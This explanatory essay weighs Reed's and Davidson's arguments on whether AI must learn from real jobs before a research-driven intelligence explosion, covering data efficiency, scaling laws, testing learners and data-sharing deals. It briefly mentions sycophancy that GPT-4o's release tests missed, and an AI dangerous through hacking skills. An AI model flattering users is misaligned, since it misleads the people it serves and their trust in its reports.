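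### Networks transfer badly, but learning algorithms may transfer well

Davidson answers the shortage of job data by distinguishing a trained network from the algorithm that trained it. The algorithm behind AlphaZero can learn either chess or Go, even though a network that has learned chess is no good at Go. In the same way, a physicist can't just start work as a doctor, but the brain that learned physics could have learned medicine. Evidence that models generalise poorly from one job to another therefore doesn't show that a better training algorithm would work only in the data centre. A bookkeeping model needn't know anything about plumbing, as long as the same algorithm can learn plumbing from a plumber's experience.

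This reply answers Reed's first step better than his second. It explains how an AI could become good at a job without practising it first, but the AI still needs to get the plumber's experience from somewhere.

The algorithm would also have to be far better than today's. Patel (2026), in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 200 million words before adulthood, while leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Larger models learn more from the same data, but this won't close the gap. In the usual equation for the error of a language model,

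L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other letters are constants, with E the error that would remain whatever the company did. Adding weights shrinks only the middle term. Patel calculates that giving infinitely many weights to a model that had made the best use of its computing power would cut the data it needs to reach the same error by only a factor of about ten. People use data thousands to millions of times more efficiently than models do. If his comparison is fair, people learn in a different way, and a company can't match their efficiency by building a larger version of its current model.

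Davidson agrees that new methods are probably necessary and lists several ways automated researchers could find them. They could improve training from scratch, although he isn't sure that this alone would match people. They could improve in-context learning, so that a model keeps its own internal "thoughts" about a job instead of a list of words. They could also have the AI generate extra practice from a small amount of real data, or search for entirely new approaches. He expects some combination to work, since the human brain shows that efficient learning is possible. Reed, however, told Transformer that even a very good automated researcher would probably be bad at finding new paradigms.

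### Judging a learner without the jobs it is for

Reed and Davidson differ most on how automated researchers would choose between several promising algorithms. Reed asks how anybody could perfect a continual learning algorithm without a diverse set of real problems to try it on. Davidson thinks digital tasks would nearly suffice. Researchers could develop an algorithm on programming and mathematics, then test it on very different tasks, such as playing World of Warcraft or using specialised accounting software and awkward government computer systems. If it learned all of these efficiently, it would probably learn ordinary jobs too. A few real tasks would serve as a final check.

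AlphaZero is weak evidence for this. Chess and Go are different games, but Understanding AI's *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* points out that chess has perfect information and simple, fixed rules, and so does Go. A computer can play either game against itself at great speed, and the result is always clear. AlphaZero shows that one algorithm can master several such tasks, but it still needed an enormous amount of practice at each one. According to Transformer, the researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor contrast it with self-driving cars, which developed in a similar way but took decades instead of hours because safety and practical limits slow each round of learning on real roads.

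The transformer is better evidence, because researchers developed it for text and it also works for images, sound and robot control, which have little in common. But researchers found this out by trying it on images and robots. We also remember the transformer because it transferred, and tend to forget designs that worked on one kind of data and failed on others. And what transferred was the ability to learn from huge amounts of data. Patel notes that millions of hours of demonstrations haven't been enough to teach robots complex, open-ended tasks. So the transformer's success doesn't show that an AI that learns efficiently from text would learn everything else efficiently too.

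Human evolution is the best evidence for Davidson's view. Natural selection shaped the brain for survival on the savanna, yet people learned to read and to do string theory. Patel argues that people probably inherit good rules for learning rather than a great deal of knowledge, and do most of their learning within a lifetime. His reason is that the genome is too small to store the brain's connections, at only about three gigabytes, while a leading model takes up terabytes. Davidson adds that AI companies have a big advantage over evolution, because they can measure whether an algorithm transfers and change it if it doesn't.

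Reed draws the opposite conclusion from evolution, because it had a rich supply of real problems to select on. He has a point, since early humans had to cope with real weather, real predators and one another. The human case shows that an algorithm can succeed at jobs that played no part in its selection, as Davidson's argument requires, but it doesn't show that a digital environment would have selected the same algorithm. Modern jobs are also an easy test for the brain in one respect, because people designed them for other people to learn.

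Reed is right about testing only if some algorithms would do equally well in every test a company can devise, yet differ greatly at real work. It is hard to say how common that would be. Simulations can include many workplace difficulties. Kongsilp's simulated users, for instance, sometimes thanked an assistant that had failed them. But somebody has to think of a difficulty before building it into a test, and OpenAI's release tests for GPT-4o left out sycophancy.

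A company would therefore want to try its algorithms on some real jobs, though it needs much less experience to judge a learner than to train one with today's methods. Suppose one algorithm masters 60% of new jobs and another masters 50%. By a standard statistical rule, the company would have to try each on roughly 400 jobs to be fairly sure of noticing the difference, which is far less than deploying AI throughout the economy. Reed himself notes that AI companies can already be their own customers for programming and for some marketing, communications and legal work.

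But if it takes a month to see whether an AI has learned a job, each round of testing takes at least a month, even if the company runs all the trials at once and has millions of AI researchers waiting for the results. In Ord's terms, real jobs would put a lower limit on the generation time. That limit would be much higher for skills whose results appear only after years, such as managing a company well. So Reed is probably right that research in the data centre needs some access to the real world, and Davidson is probably right that fairly little access would be enough for many jobs.

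### A thousand people with cameras

An efficient learner would still have to learn each occupation. Forethought estimates how long this would take if everybody cooperated. In every occupation, 1,000 people could record their screens and wear head-mounted cameras. After four months, the AI would have about 300 years of experience of each job. Skills specific to a single role would take longer, because the AI would have to follow the one person in that role, like an apprentice.

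The cost looks manageable. Paying each person an extra $1,000 a month would cost $4 million for one occupation and $4 billion for 1,000 occupations. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to Transformer.

It is less certain how much an AI could learn from the recordings. Four months of full-time work by 1,000 people is around 660,000 hours, only about one and a half times the driving in Waymo's scaling study. The study's researchers suspected that limited data was still holding their models back. So with today's algorithms, 300 years of experience would be modest even for a single skill. Davidson's estimate makes sense only if the new learner, which needs less data, already exists.

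Three hundred years of work by many people at once also differs from one long career. Four months of recordings from 1,000 bookkeepers wouldn't cover a complete financial year at any firm. The AI would see many year-end accounts if the dates were right, but it wouldn't see how a choice made in January caused trouble in December. The recordings would also show only what people did. To learn what would have happened if they had done something else, the AI would have to start doing the work itself.

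Employers may refuse to share their data with an AI company that also serves their rivals, and Forethought calls this the bigger uncertainty. Davidson thinks two kinds of deal could overcome their reluctance. An AI trained on a firm's data would be useful far beyond that firm, so the AI company could buy the data for more than the firm ever expected to earn from it, perhaps paying in its own shares. Or the AI company could train a version of the model that works only for that firm. The firm would then keep its advantage, but in an AI instead of its employees' knowledge.

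A buyout can fail even when everybody could gain from it. In an example from Forethought, three sandwich companies each earn $1 a year. If all three sell their knowledge to the AI company, the industry's profits rise from $3 to $9. If only two sell, profits rise to $5, but the third company can take $4 of that because it holds the only knowledge the AI company still lacks. The two sellers are left with $1 between them, less than the $2 they had before. If all three sell, at least one gets no more than $3 and could do better by holding out for $4. The companies might coordinate and share the gains equally, but this isn't guaranteed.

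Davidson finds the exclusive deal more convincing, and it resembles what Devotion and Trajectory already offer. The deal would help AI take over jobs but would add nothing to Patel's shared model. Davidson acknowledges that learning would be slower than with pooled data. He expects that once one company in a competitive industry adopts AI, the others will soon have to follow. He guesses that AI would learn to automate most work in such industries within a year of the software explosion. His guess doesn't cover hospitals, schools and governments, where competition is weaker and the rules are stricter.

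### Which would come first?

In Davidson's account, much as in Kokotajlo's, research comes first and deployment follows. Patel's merged model could still appear at the end, but it wouldn't cause the explosion. Deployment would give an already superintelligent researcher the skills of every other occupation. The change would seem sudden to people outside the AI companies, because most of it would happen before they had worked with the new system.

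If Reed is right, AI has to enter each field before it can become superhuman there. He thinks AI companies may take over industries one by one, either by getting data from the firms in them or by running such businesses themselves. The blog Wyclif's Dust also predicts that AI will master one domain after another slowly, because unwritten skills may not transfer even from a town planner's job in Leeds to the same job in Bristol. It adds that this could be true even of an AI with superhuman basic abilities, since very clever people also take a long time to learn a new job.

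Even if AI must be deployed before it can become broadly superintelligent, deployment would not necessarily cause an intelligence explosion. Reed argues that work experience is necessary for broad superintelligence, while Patel claimed that it would be enough to produce superintelligence quickly if the AI could learn as humans do. Somebody who accepts Reed's argument could still expect decades of gradual progress. Transformer says the two camps disagree mainly about timing. One expects the world to change within months of automated AI research, and the other expects this to take perhaps five years, perhaps 20, or longer.

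Research and deployment could also develop together, which is closest to what AI companies were doing in 2026. Grok 4.5's training, for example, included Cursor's records of programmers at work. Hired experts supply the skills that customers' records don't cover. A commenter on Epoch AI's newsletter expected that, by the time AI research is automated, companies will have spent tens of billions of dollars on training environments for every kind of knowledge work. In that case, the AI that takes over research would already know a great deal about other jobs, and the data centre would never have been isolated from real-world work. Davidson writes that his phases will overlap, and that research and deployment would blend much more if no software explosion occurs.

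When AI research and deployment develop together, each can delay the other. Companies may have to wait months to see whether a new learner can do real jobs, which would limit the benefit of faster research. More deployment doesn't help much if the learner forgets old skills or learns from the wrong feedback. The combined process could still be much faster than either alone, because customers reveal the problems and automated researchers work on all of them at once.

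Reed concludes from his order of events that governments may be paying too much attention to the AI that companies use internally, and that organisations with valuable data have more bargaining power than they realise. He mentions Ukraine, which already uses this leverage, and Europe, which has a long record in science and industry. His advice to data holders is sensible if real experience is as scarce as he believes, but his advice to governments doesn't follow. Hacking and AI research are among the skills an AI can learn best in a data centre, and an AI that was superhuman only at those two could do great harm without ever learning to run a company.
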